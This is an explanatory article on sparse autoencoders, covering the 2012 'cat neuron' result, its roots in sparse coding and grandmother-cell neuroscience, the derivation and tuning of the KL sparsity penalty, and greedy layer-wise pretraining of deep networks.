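# Sparse autoencoders in early deep learning and the 2012 cat neuron

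## Background: learning features without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its internal elements near zero at any one time. Between about 2006 and 2013, researchers trained such networks on unlabelled images and sound. They hoped to obtain features, meaning measurements of the input that make a later task such as recognition easier, without designing them by hand. The best-known result came from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), in which a team at Google and Stanford trained a very large network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The team reported single elements that responded selectively to faces, cats' faces and human bodies. The element that responded to cats' faces became famous as the "cat neuron".

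### Why researchers wanted unlabelled data

In supervised learning, the standard method then and now for many tasks, the algorithm gets examples paired with the right answers, which people have to supply. Le and colleagues write that building a face detector required a large collection of images labeled as containing faces, often with a box drawn around each face.

Researchers also had to decide what to feed the algorithm in place of raw pixels. A typical hand-made feature counted how many edges of each orientation fell in each small patch of the picture. Ng, in his Stanford lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*, guessed that "hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers" had spent years designing features by hand for vision, audio and text. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in the survey *Representation Learning*, saw this work as making up for the inability of learning algorithms to extract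 the useful information from the data.

Unlabelled images, by contrast, were nearly free. Using them well depends on an assumption, which Bengio and colleagues spell out, that some of the factors that explain how the inputs vary also explain the labels. Photographs differ largely because they show different objects, so a representation that separates the causes of variation should make the object easy to identify. When a label depends on something that barely affects the pixels, unlabelled images are less likely to help. Ng acknowledged that in computer vision the plain sparse autoencoder did not match the best hand-designed features, though more elaborate versions often equalled or beat them.

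### Units, layers and weights

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve f. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For three inputs:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Ng uses the sigmoid function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 1 and the bias is −2. Inputs of 1, 0 and 1 then give a total of 1 and an activation of about 0.73, while inputs of 0, 1 and 0 give a total of −3 and an activation of about 0.05. The weights and bias determine which input patterns the unit responds to.

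Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Their activations form a vector, which is the input to the next layer. A layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer because the training data do not specify what its values should be.

Training a network means finding weights that keep its error low. The weights start at small random values. The network processes some examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the output error would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats many times. The starting values are random because if all the weights began equal, all the hidden units in a layer would receive the same corrections and end up computing the same thing.

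### Autoencoders and the problem of copying

An autoencoder applies this machinery to unlabelled data by making each input its own target. One half, the encoder, turns the input x into a vector of hidden activations h. The other half, the decoder, turns h back into a reconstruction r:

h = f(Wx + b)

r = g(W′h + d)

Here W and W′ are tables of weights, b and d are biases, and g is the decoder's curve, which may be a straight line. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the squared difference between r and x small across the training examples. Researchers wanted the features, h, and had no use for the reconstruction because they already had the original.

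What an autoencoder learns therefore depends on what prevents it from reconstructing its input perfectly. In Ng's example, the input is a 10-by-10-pixel image and the hidden layer has 50 units, so the network must reconstruct 100 pixel values from 50 activations. It would do this poorly if the pixels were independent random numbers. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and the network can use such regularities to represent the image with fewer numbers. The result is often close to that of principal components analysis, an older statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Bengio and colleagues note that the two methods find the same subspace when the autoencoder has a linear encoder and decoder and is trained with squared error.

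If the same autoencoder has 150 hidden units, its hidden layer is overcomplete, meaning that it has more units than the input has dimensions. Larochelle (2012) points out in the lecture slides *Autoencoder* that each hidden unit could then copy a different component of the input. The first unit would have a nonzero weight only on the first pixel, the second only on the second pixel, and so on, with 50 units left over. The decoder would return each value to its original pixel. Small encoder weights would keep the values near the middle of the sigmoid, where it is almost straight, and large decoder weights would scale them back up with little distortion. Reconstruction error would be almost zero for both photographs and television static, although the hidden layer would only hold copies of the pixels. A low error alone is therefore no evidence that an overcomplete autoencoder has found any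 structure in its data.

Training does not always produce this result. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal found in 2007 that overcomplete autoencoders with no added constraint could still learn features that helped a classifier, although the training objective did not guarantee it.

Keeping the hidden layer narrow prevents the network from simply copying its input. But a narrow layer represents every image with the same few numbers, whereas a wide layer can use a different small set of units for each image, and the number of possible sets is enormous. Bengio and colleagues observe that successful uses of related methods tended to favour overcomplete layers. A wide layer can avoid copying if it is required to be sparse, meaning that most hidden units stay near zero on most inputs.

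A sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from copying its input because copying keeps most of its units active. Nearly every pixel in a photograph has some brightness, so nearly every copying unit would be active on nearly every image. When activity is penalized, the network does better with units that each match a pattern common to many images, since a few of those can account for most of any single picture. Ng uses a KL divergence penalty on any hidden unit whose average activation strays from a small target such as 0.05. Another way to discourage copying is to use a denoising autoencoder, which receives a corrupted input and has to restore the clean version, so copying the input leaves the corruption in place and increases the error.

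### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

The taste for sparsity came from neuroscience. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, so-called simple cells respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether those preferences might follow from the statistics of natural scenes. They treated a patch of an image as a weighted sum of small template images φ, which they called basis functions:

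I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Each patch has its own coefficients a, but all patches share the same templates. The procedure minimised the squared difference between each patch and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that was smaller for codes with fewer non-zero coefficients when total variance was equal. It held the templates fixed while solving for each patch's best coefficients, then adjusted the templates slightly after every 100 patches to reduce the remaining error.

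The data were patches of 16 by 16 pixels cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches the 192 templates had settled, and the vast majority were edge-like stripes, each confined to a small area and tuned to one orientation and scale. The templates roughly matched real simple cells, but they were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales.

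Two comparisons make the result more convincing than the resemblance alone. Principal components analysis, run on similar patches, gave patterns that covered the whole patch. It gave identical-looking patterns for artificial noise that had the same overall frequency content as natural scenes but no edges, so it was not picking up edges. Olshausen and Field also ran their algorithm on artificial images built from known ingredients, such as isolated pixels or gratings, and it recovered those ingredients, so it did not produce edges regardless of the input.

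The experiment showed that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are enough to produce filters of this kind. It did not establish whether the brain arrives at them the same way. The model also left out other properties of simple cells, such as sensitivity to the direction of motion, and the more complicated cells at later stages. Olshausen and Field (1997) later discussed overcomplete codes as a possible strategy of the visual cortex in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

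Sparse coding is closely related to the autoencoder. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an autoencoder with a linear decoder and an encoder that needs a great deal of computation, since it must search for the best coefficients for each new image. An ordinary encoder computes its output in one pass, which matters a lot with millions of images.

Le and colleagues name this work as a strong influence and also describe its limits. Sparse coding has a single layer and finds edges, and most later unsupervised methods had also produced only edge or blob detectors. A deep network from 2009 had learned to detect faces, but it was trained only on aligned images of faces, and choosing and aligning those images is already a form of supervision.

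### The grandmother neuron

For features more complex than edges, the 2012 team looked to another idea from neuroscience, the "grandmother neuron", a brain cell that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing, such as one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon removes some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother from a patient's brain. The patient still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. The opposing view is ensemble coding, in which many cells each respond somewhat differently to many faces, and only the pattern across all of them identifies the grandmother.

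Le and colleagues state the conjecture about the human brain and cite two sets of recordings to support it. The older set is from monkeys. *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (Desimone, Albright and colleagues, 1984) surveyed 151 cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using bars and edges as well as objects such as a model head, a hand, a banana and a toy snake. Of the 110 cells that responded well enough to study, 44 showed no clear preference, three preferred faces and two preferred hands. The team then searched a small zone where earlier work had found face cells. In that zone, 17 of 50 cells responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to anything else.

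Those cells detected more than edges. Removing the eyes or the snout from a picture of a monkey's face cut one cell's response by about 40%, and scrambling the parts nearly eliminated it. But the face cells responded to every face the team tried, human or monkey, so at best they detected faces as a category. Gross, a member of the team, later wrote that most face-selective cells fail a strict test for grandmother cells, because even the most selective usually respond to a variety of faces, though more weakly.

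The human recordings look closer to Lettvin's story. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes picked up 343 single cells and 650 clusters of cells whose signals could not be told apart. Of these 993 sources, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. In a set of 87 pictures, one cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another cell fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name.

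Quian Quiroga and colleagues still did not conclude that each cell responds to only one thing. Eight of the 51 sources responded to two different people or objects. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. And if each cell responded to just one thing, a set of fewer than a hundred pictures would hardly ever include it. Finding effective pictures at all therefore suggests that each cell responds to other things too. Members of the team also argued in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that if a few electrodes can find one Aniston cell, there are probably more of them.

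These cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region that serves memory. Rey, Gori and colleagues argued in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* (2020) that cells there tend not to represent sensory features, which other parts of the cortex handle. A unit in a network that receives only pixels has more in common with the monkeys' face cells than with the Halle Berry cell.

None of this undermines the 2012 project, because Le and colleagues did not need one cell per concept. They called the selectivity of brain cells a matter of active investigation and asked the narrower question of whether a unit selective for faces could arise from unlabelled images. If it could, they reasoned, then a baby might, at least in principle, learn to group faces together from seeing many of them, without instruction or reward.

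### From 2006 to the present

Bengio and colleagues date the start of deep learning to 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto trained networks of several layers to classify handwritten digits and beat the leading method's error rate of 1.4%. The group built the networks from restricted Boltzmann machines, which are probabilistic relatives of the autoencoder, and first trained the layers one by one without labels. In 2007 Bengio's group replaced these machines with autoencoders, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, later the second author of the cat paper, and others added sparsity. Denoising autoencoders followed in 2008. In 2011 an entry using unsupervised pretraining, which sets a network's initial weights by training on unlabelled data, won a public contest in transferring knowledge between tasks.

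The cat paper appeared at a conference in Edinburgh in the summer of 2012. Later that year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on labels from the start and cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, from 26.1% to 15.3%. Over the next few years most researchers working on images gave up the older kind of unsupervised pretraining. Sparse autoencoders returned to prominence in 2023, when Anthropic and other groups began training them on the activations of language models to interpret those models.

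The name "sparse autoencoder" now covers two practices with nearly the same mathematics. In the older one, the input x is raw data such as pixels, and the hidden units supply features for a later task, usually judged by how well a classifier performs with them. In the newer one, x is the vector of activations from a layer of a network already trained for another purpose. The autoencoder's hidden units, called latents, are meant to break that vector into parts that a person can understand, and the original network is unchanged. The 2012 cat unit belongs to the older practice. It was part of the network that processed the images, whereas a latent that responds to cats belongs to a second network, trained afterwards on the first one's activations.

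## Training a sparse autoencoder with a KL sparsity target

Ng's lecture notes for CS294A, a Stanford course, give a complete recipe for a sparse autoencoder with one hidden layer. The hidden and output units are all sigmoid units, so anyone following the recipe must first rescale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. The recipe's penalty is still in use, and *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization*, a 2025 thesis, defines sparsity with the same formula.

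### The objective

Training looks for the weights and biases that minimise one number, the objective, which is a sum of three costs:

J = (1/m) Σᵢ ½‖r(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + (λ/2) Σ W² + β Σⱼ KL(ρ‖ρ̂ⱼ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, halved and averaged over the m training examples x⁽ⁱ⁾. The second term, weight decay, penalizes the square of every weight in the encoder and decoder, but not the biases, and λ sets its strength. The last term is the sparsity penalty, summed over the hidden units j, and β sets its strength.

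The penalty depends on each hidden unit's average activation over the whole training set:

ρ̂ⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ hⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Ng measures the mismatch between this average and the target ρ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the distributions are two biased coins, one landing heads with probability ρ and the other with probability ρ̂. The divergence is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ, rises as ρ̂ moves away from ρ in either direction, and goes to infinity as ρ̂ approaches 0 or 1. A sigmoid unit's average activation can be used as ρ̂ because it lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. Ng writes that many other penalties also give reasonable results.

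### Deriving the extra term

Backpropagation works with an error term δ for each unit, which is the rate at which the error on one example changes with the unit's total input z. Without a sparsity penalty, the error term of hidden unit j is

δⱼ = (Σₖ W′ₖⱼ δₖ) f′(zⱼ)

The sum in brackets is the rate at which the error changes with unit j's activation. Each term is the error term of an output unit k multiplied by the weight of its connection from j. Multiplying the sum by the sigmoid's slope, f′(zⱼ), gives the rate at which the error changes with j's total input, zⱼ. The slope is f′(z) = h(1 − h), where h is the unit's activation. It peaks at 0.25 when h is 0.5 and is almost zero when h is close to 0 or 1.

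Only two parts of the penalty contain ρ̂, namely −ρ log ρ̂ and −(1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ̂). Differentiating them gives the slope of the penalty:

dKL/dρ̂ = −ρ/ρ̂ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂)

If a unit's activation on a single example rises by a small amount ε, its average rises by ε/m, and the objective rises by β times the slope times ε/m. The reconstruction error of that example also carries a factor of 1/m. The factor is therefore common to both, and the penalty simply joins the sum in the brackets:

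δⱼ = (Σₖ W′ₖⱼ δₖ + β(−ρ/ρ̂ⱼ + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))) f′(zⱼ)

The rest of backpropagation is unchanged. The gradient for the weight from pixel i to unit j is the average of δⱼxᵢ over the examples, plus λ times the weight. The gradient for unit j's bias is the average of δⱼ.

This changes one line of code, but the new term contains ρ̂ⱼ, so the program has to run every training example through the encoder and average the activations before it can start backpropagation. If the activations do not all fit in memory, the program has to compute them twice, once for the averages and again for the gradients.

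### The effect on quiet and busy units

With the target at 0.05, a unit whose average activation is 0.20 is four times as active as it should be. Its penalty is 0.05 log(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.80), or about −0.069 + 0.163 = 0.094. The slope of the penalty with respect to average activation is about −0.25 + 1.19 = 0.94. Because the slope is positive, training to reduce the penalty makes the unit less active.

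A unit that averages 0.01 is nearly dead. Its penalty is only about 0.041, but the slope is −5 + 0.96, or about −4.0, which is more than four times as steep as for the busy unit. Because the slope is negative, training makes this unit more active.

| Average activation ρ̂ | Penalty | Slope | Slope × ρ̂(1 − ρ̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.148 | −49 | −0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | −4.0 | −0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
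| 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.495 | 1.8 | 0.45 |

The slope alone overstates the penalty's effect on a unit with low activation, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there and a change in the weights hardly alters the activation. The last column accounts for this by giving the slope with respect to the unit's total input. Assuming the unit has the same activation on every example, this slope simplifies to ρ̂ − ρ. It therefore levels off near −0.05 as the activation approaches zero, instead of growing without limit or vanishing.

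That steady push can revive a dead unit. The gradient from the reconstruction error passes through the same flat part of the sigmoid but fades to nothing, so it can't revive the unit on its own. The push is weaker than the table suggests for real units, because their activations vary across examples. It is weakest for a unit that switches sharply between almost 0 and almost 1, since the sigmoid is flat at both ends.

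*Autoencoders* (2020), a survey, presents the KL target and an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations as the two ways to make an autoencoder sparse. Unlike the KL target, the L1 penalty has the same positive slope whether a unit averages 0.20 or 0.01, because sigmoid activations are always positive, so it pushes both units down. Only the reconstruction error can counter this push, and it has almost no effect on a unit whose activation is already near zero. Bengio and colleagues considered L1 the most natural choice because sparse coding uses it, but noted that few papers on sparse autoencoders did and that nobody had yet compared the alternatives clearly.

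The KL target's upward push also has a drawback. Suppose a unit responds strongly to a pattern that appears in 1% of the images and to nothing else. Its average activation is about 0.01, so with ρ = 0.05 the penalty pushes the weights towards values that make the unit respond to other things as well. An L1 penalty does not push activations up, so a unit can respond as rarely as its pattern appears.

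### From a squared penalty to cross-entropy

Targets for average activity predate Ng's notes. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used one with a restricted Boltzmann machine, in which each hidden unit turns on at random with a probability given by the sigmoid function. Ordinary restricted Boltzmann machines tended to have many units on at once, and the team suspected that sparsity was the key to learning edge-like filters. For each hidden unit they added a squared penalty, λ(p − q)², where p is the target and q is the average probability that the unit is on. They set p to 0.02 for the first layer and 0.05 for the second.

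Each training step made an ordinary learning update to all the weights and biases, then a second update to reduce the penalty. In the second update, Lee and colleagues changed only the biases, which directly control how often units turn on, to limit the harm from sampling error. They trained on minibatches of 200 image patches, while the penalty refers to an average over all 100,000 patches. The gradient of the squared penalty multiplies (p − q) by the rate at which q changes, and if both factors come from the same 200 patches, they share the same sampling error. Such errors do not cancel out over many minibatches, so the estimated gradient is systematically off.

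In Toronto, Nair and Hinton (2009), in *3D Object Recognition with Deep Belief Nets*, used a different penalty on a network that classified pairs of photographs as animals, humans, planes, trucks or cars. Theirs was the cross-entropy between the desired and actual probabilities:

C(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is the KL divergence plus a constant. Writing out the logarithms in the divergence gives

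KL(p‖q) = C(p, q) + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and the added terms contain only the target, which does not change during training. With p = 0.05 the two penalties always differ by about 0.199. At q = 0.20, for example, the cross-entropy is 0.292 and the divergence 0.094. Their gradients are identical, so training with one is the same as training with the other. In 2011 the Stanford group adopted the divergence for sparse autoencoders and credited it to Hinton.

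Cross-entropy differs from the squared penalty of 2007 mainly in its effect on units with low activation. Under the simplifying assumption used in the table, the push from a squared penalty is 2(q − p) × q(1 − q). With a target p of 0.05, that is 0.048 for a unit with q = 0.20 and −0.0008 for a unit with q = 0.01. The push on the more active unit is about 60 times as strong, whatever the weight of the penalty. With cross-entropy, it is less than 4 times as strong. Nair and Hinton list reviving units far below the target as an added advantage of their penalty.

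They applied the penalty to the incoming weights as well as the biases. Hinton (2010) explained why in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. If the penalty acts only on the bias, the bias typically keeps falling to make the unit active less often, while the ordinary learning rule keeps raising the weights to make the unit more useful. Bengio and colleagues later gave a similar warning about penalising the bias, adding that the compensation could make optimisation harder.

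Stanford had been guarding against a noisy estimate, and Toronto against a tug-of-war between two sets of parameters. Nair and Hinton handled the noise in another way, with a running average that they updated after every minibatch of 100 examples:

q_new = 0.9 q_old + 0.1 q_current

The estimate then reflects roughly the last thousand examples, so one unusual minibatch has little effect on it. Ng's recipe avoids this problem when the program computes ρ̂ over the whole training set.

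Ng's own group eventually agreed with the Toronto group. In the *Supplementary Document for "On Optimization Methods for Deep Learning"* (2011), Le, Ngiam, Ng and others wrote that the 2007 learning rule was incorrect because it updated only the biases. A unit's activity also depends on its weights, so the gradient of the penalty has a component for each weight. They trained sparse autoencoders on handwritten digits with the full gradient and obtained detectors for pen strokes, much as the 2007 team had. The faulty rule had evidently not prevented the 2007 team from finding useful features.

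*Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014) reports that large negative biases are also common in autoencoders trained with other constraints, such as corrupted inputs, instead of a sparsity target. It argues that these biases damage the learned representation. Encoding without them after training gave the best results then known on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, among methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

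### Choosing the settings

No theory determines the value of ρ. Nair and Hinton tried several values and found that 0.1 worked well, and Hinton recommends between 0.01 and 0.1 in his guide. The vectorization exercise in Unsupervised Feature Learning and Deep Learning (UFLDL), the tutorial that grew out of Ng's course, lists settings that worked on 10,000 handwritten digits: 196 hidden units, ρ = 0.1, λ = 0.003 and β = 3.

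The strength β is harder to choose. The *Autoencoders* survey treats the target probability as the thing to adjust instead of a penalty strength, and its objective has no β, but in practice the strength matters a lot. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), by Makhzani and Frey, reports that the KL method works only for certain targets and that a suitable strength is often very hard to find. Hinton plots a histogram of the units' average activities and adjusts the strength until they lie near the target. Some spread is healthy because some patterns are more common than others, so if the activities cluster tightly around the target, the penalty is too strong and is interfering with the main task of modelling the data.

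Makhzani and Frey also point out that the KL penalty limits which type of unit can be used. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its average activation can exceed 1, and the formula then requires the logarithm of a negative number.

On large datasets, computing ρ̂ exactly before every update is too slow. In *On Optimization Methods for Deep Learning*, Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2011) trained autoencoders with 10,000 hidden units on handwritten digits. They estimated ρ̂ by blending each minibatch's average with a running estimate, so that the result covered at least about 1,000 examples. They compared stochastic gradient descent, which makes many quick updates from small minibatches, with two methods that make fewer, more accurate updates from large ones. The large-batch methods were faster even without a sparsity penalty, and the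 penalty widened the gap. With small minibatches, the estimate of ρ̂ was so noisy that the team had to take small steps to keep training stable.

Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so an autoencoder can greatly lower its error just by reproducing broad areas of light and dark. Ng therefore whitened the images first, which makes adjacent pixels less correlated and leaves relatively more of the error in fine detail such as edges. Whitening is not always necessary, since Lee and colleagues got similar results with and without it on handwritten digits.

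More hidden units do not always help. The Stanford group's supplement compares autoencoders with 196, 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units on digit images of 784 pixels. Good features became harder to learn as the number of hidden units grew, and the features in the larger networks looked more like complete digits than strokes. A unit that stores a whole training image can easily meet a sparsity target because it responds to few other images.

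### Finding bugs and stuck units

Mistakes in the code are hard to notice because, as Ng warns, a faulty implementation of backpropagation often learns something that looks reasonable. His remedy is to check the gradient numerically. The program raises one parameter θ by a small ε, computes the objective, lowers θ by the same amount from its original value, and computes the objective again:

dJ/dθ ≈ (J(θ + ε) − J(θ − ε)) / 2ε

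With ε = 0.0001, this estimate and the gradient from backpropagation should usually agree to at least four significant digits. With a much smaller ε, such as 10⁻²⁰, rounding error would make the estimate unreliable. For the sparsity term, the program must recompute the average activations ρ̂ after each parameter change, because they depend on the parameters too.

The numerical gradient check is slow because it evaluates the objective twice for each parameter. In UFLDL's *Exercise* on the sparse autoencoder, students train a network with 64 inputs, 25 hidden units and 64 outputs. It has 3,289 weights and biases, so one check needs 6,578 evaluations. The exercise suggests checking a tiny version first, with ten examples and one or two hidden units, and switching the check off for training. It also suggests starting with λ and β at zero, so that students can verify the reconstruction gradient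 before adding the other terms.

Correct code can still produce units that are always off or always on. Such a unit gives the decoder the same number for every image, which the decoder's bias could supply just as well. To spot these units, Hinton recommends plotting a grid with hidden units on one axis and the examples in a minibatch on the other, shading each square by how active the unit is. When training goes well, the grid looks random. A uniform line across the examples indicates a stuck unit, and a line across the units indicates an example that activates unusually many or few of them.

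Well-chosen starting biases can keep some units from getting stuck. Hinton suggests setting each hidden bias to log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), about −2.94 for a target of 0.05. With small random weights, every unit then starts close to its target. For units that get stuck later, he considers a sparsity target a better fix than weight decay. He adds that someone who only wants to fix stuck units could set the target at 0.5, even though the result would not be sparse.

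### Why an average does not guarantee sparse codes

The KL penalty depends on each unit's average activation over many inputs, not on how many units are active for any one input. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* describes sparse autoencoders as limiting how many units are active at a given time, but the formula it gives does not impose that limit.

If each of 100 hidden units is fully active on 50 of 1,000 images and inactive on the rest, every unit's average activation is exactly the target of 0.05 and the penalty is zero. This is true whether the activity is spread evenly, with five units active on each image, or all 100 units are active on the same 50 images and none are active on the other 950.

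The reconstruction error rules out the second arrangement. The 950 images would all have the same hidden activations, so the decoder would return the same picture for each.

Each unit can also satisfy the target, less obviously, by keeping its activation near 0.05 on every image, with tiny variations that copy one pixel. This is the same copying solution as before, moved from the middle of the sigmoid to its lower end, and it can reconstruct the image very accurately. Weight decay discourages it. The sigmoid's slope near 0.05 is about 0.0475, so with an encoder weight of 0.1, a full-range change in a pixel changes the activation by less than 0.005. A linear decoder would need a weight of about 210 to undo that, and weight decay penalizes the square of that weight. The sparse codes that Ng's recipe produces therefore depend on all three terms of the objective.

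Makhzani and Frey call the KL method's property "lifetime sparsity", since it concerns one unit's behaviour over the whole dataset. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) instead enforces sparsity for each input by dividing the hidden units into groups and making exactly one unit per group active. The same few units could still be active every time while the others go unused, so the paper adds a KL penalty on each group's average over a batch, which pushes the units towards being active equally often. Many of the sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on language models also fix the number of active units.

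### Edge detectors from image patches

Ng's demonstration used whitened 10×10-pixel patches of natural images and 100 hidden units. With as many units as pixels, the network could have copied one pixel to each unit. To see what it had learned instead, Ng worked out which input activates each unit most.

The sigmoid always rises with its input, so the task is to make the weighted sum Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ as large as possible, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel j to hidden unit i. The question needs a limit on the size of the input, or the answer would be infinitely bright and dark pixels. Ng requires the squares of the pixel values to add up to no more than 1. The best input then points in the same direction as the unit's weights:

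xⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / √(Σₖ Wᵢₖ²)

For a unit with two inputs and weights of 3 and −4, the root is 5 and the preferred input is (0.6, −0.8). This input adds 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 to the unit's total, more than any other input within the limit. For the 100-pixel patches, the formula gives a small picture of each unit's weights, scaled to a common size.

Ng's 100 pictures showed edges at various positions and orientations, much like the templates that Olshausen and Field had found with sparse coding. Students who do the UFLDL exercise train on 8-by-8 patches from ten photographs and should get similar pictures after about five minutes of computing. The exercise page also shows failed results from buggy code or badly chosen settings.

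The edges are good evidence that the recipe works but little evidence for the KL target in particular. Lee and colleagues had obtained similar filters with a squared penalty and a different kind of network. They also found that a restricted Boltzmann machine with no sparsity penalty could sometimes learn edges, given long training and the right settings. A sparsity penalty seems to make edge detectors much easier to get, and its exact form matters less.

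The pictures also need careful reading because real images do not obey the limit on size, as McCormick points out in *Deep Learning Tutorial*, a set of notes on the exercise. The unit with weights 3 and −4 gets a total of 5 from its preferred input but 6 from the input (2, 0), which matches its weights less well but is larger. Likewise, a high-contrast patch can activate an edge detector more than a faint patch with exactly the right edge. McCormick suspects that whitening reduces the problem by making the contrast of the inputs more similar.

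The formula also applies only to units connected directly to the pixels. A unit in a higher layer receives the sigmoid activations of other units, so no single set of pixel weights describes its response.

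## Stacking sparse layers to pretrain a deep network

Ng's recipe trains a single hidden layer, which finds edges when trained on natural images. More complex features seemed to need more layers. A network with one very wide hidden layer can in principle approximate any function, but Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007), point to theoretical results suggesting that a deep network can represent some functions with far fewer units, sometimes exponentially fewer. But "we can't build the second layer features by hand," as LeCun (2008) wrote in the slides of a talk, *Deep Learning*.

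Backpropagation from random starting weights often gave poor results in networks with several hidden layers. From 2006, researchers avoided this problem by training the layers one at a time without labels, a method called greedy layer-wise training.

### The procedure

With sparse autoencoders as the building blocks, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the raw images x, then discard its decoder.
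2. Freeze the encoder's weights and run every image through it, so that each image becomes a vector of activations, h¹ = f(W¹x + b¹).
3. Train a second sparse autoencoder on these vectors. It has to reconstruct h¹, not the pixels, and its encoder computes h² = f(W²h¹ + b²). Further layers follow in the same way.
4. Add a classifier on top of the last layer, with one output unit per class.
5. Fine-tune the whole network on labelled images, using backpropagation to adjust the weights in every layer.

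The classifier usually turns the total inputs a of its output units into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class c) = e^(a_c) / Σₖ e^(a_k)

For example, totals of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct class.

The second layer can learn new features because its input is the first layer's activations instead of pixels. When a long contour crosses an image, several edge detectors along it are active together, and one second-layer unit can represent the whole group. The method is "greedy" because each layer is trained only to represent its own input well, regardless of whether the result helps later layers. The lower layers can adapt to the upper ones only during fine-tuning.

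### The first stacked networks

Each of the restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) in the 2006 network from Toronto has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, joined by connections that work in both directions. The data determine how likely each hidden unit is to turn on, and the hidden units then generate a reconstruction of the data through the same connections. Training strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often for real data than for reconstructions, and weakens it if they are on together less often.

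Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, stacked three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and trained them on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Where the procedure above adds a separate classifier, they added ten label units to the input of the top RBM, which learned how labels and activations go together. Fine-tuning then improved the network as a joint model of images and labels. The network misclassified 2.49% of the test digits after layer-by-layer training and 1.25% after fine-tuning. The whole process took about a week.

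That is 125 mistakes on 10,000 test images, compared with 151 for the best network trained by backpropagation alone. Neither used information about how the pixels are arranged. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, had already reached 95 mistakes.

Hinton and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for stacking. They proved that, in an idealised version of their method, training an added layer never lowers a certain bound on the probability the model assigns to its training data. The faster approximation they used in practice does not have this guarantee.

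Neither this network nor the stacked autoencoders of Bengio's group had a sparsity constraint. In New York, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, built one into the network itself. Between the encoder and the decoder they placed a function that compares a unit's current value z with its recent history:

h(k) = η e^(βz(k)) / ζ(k)

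ζ(k) = η e^(βz(k)) + (1 − η) ζ(k − 1)

Here k counts the training images, ζ is a running average, η sets how sparse the unit is and β sets how sharply it responds. For patches of natural images the team used η = 0.02 and β = 1. If a unit's z has long been 0, then ζ is 1 and the output is 0.02. If z suddenly rises to 5, the output rises to about 0.75, but if z stays at 5, the running average rises too and the output falls back to 0.02. A unit therefore cannot be strongly active all the time, so this method enforces lifetime sparsity, as the KL target does.

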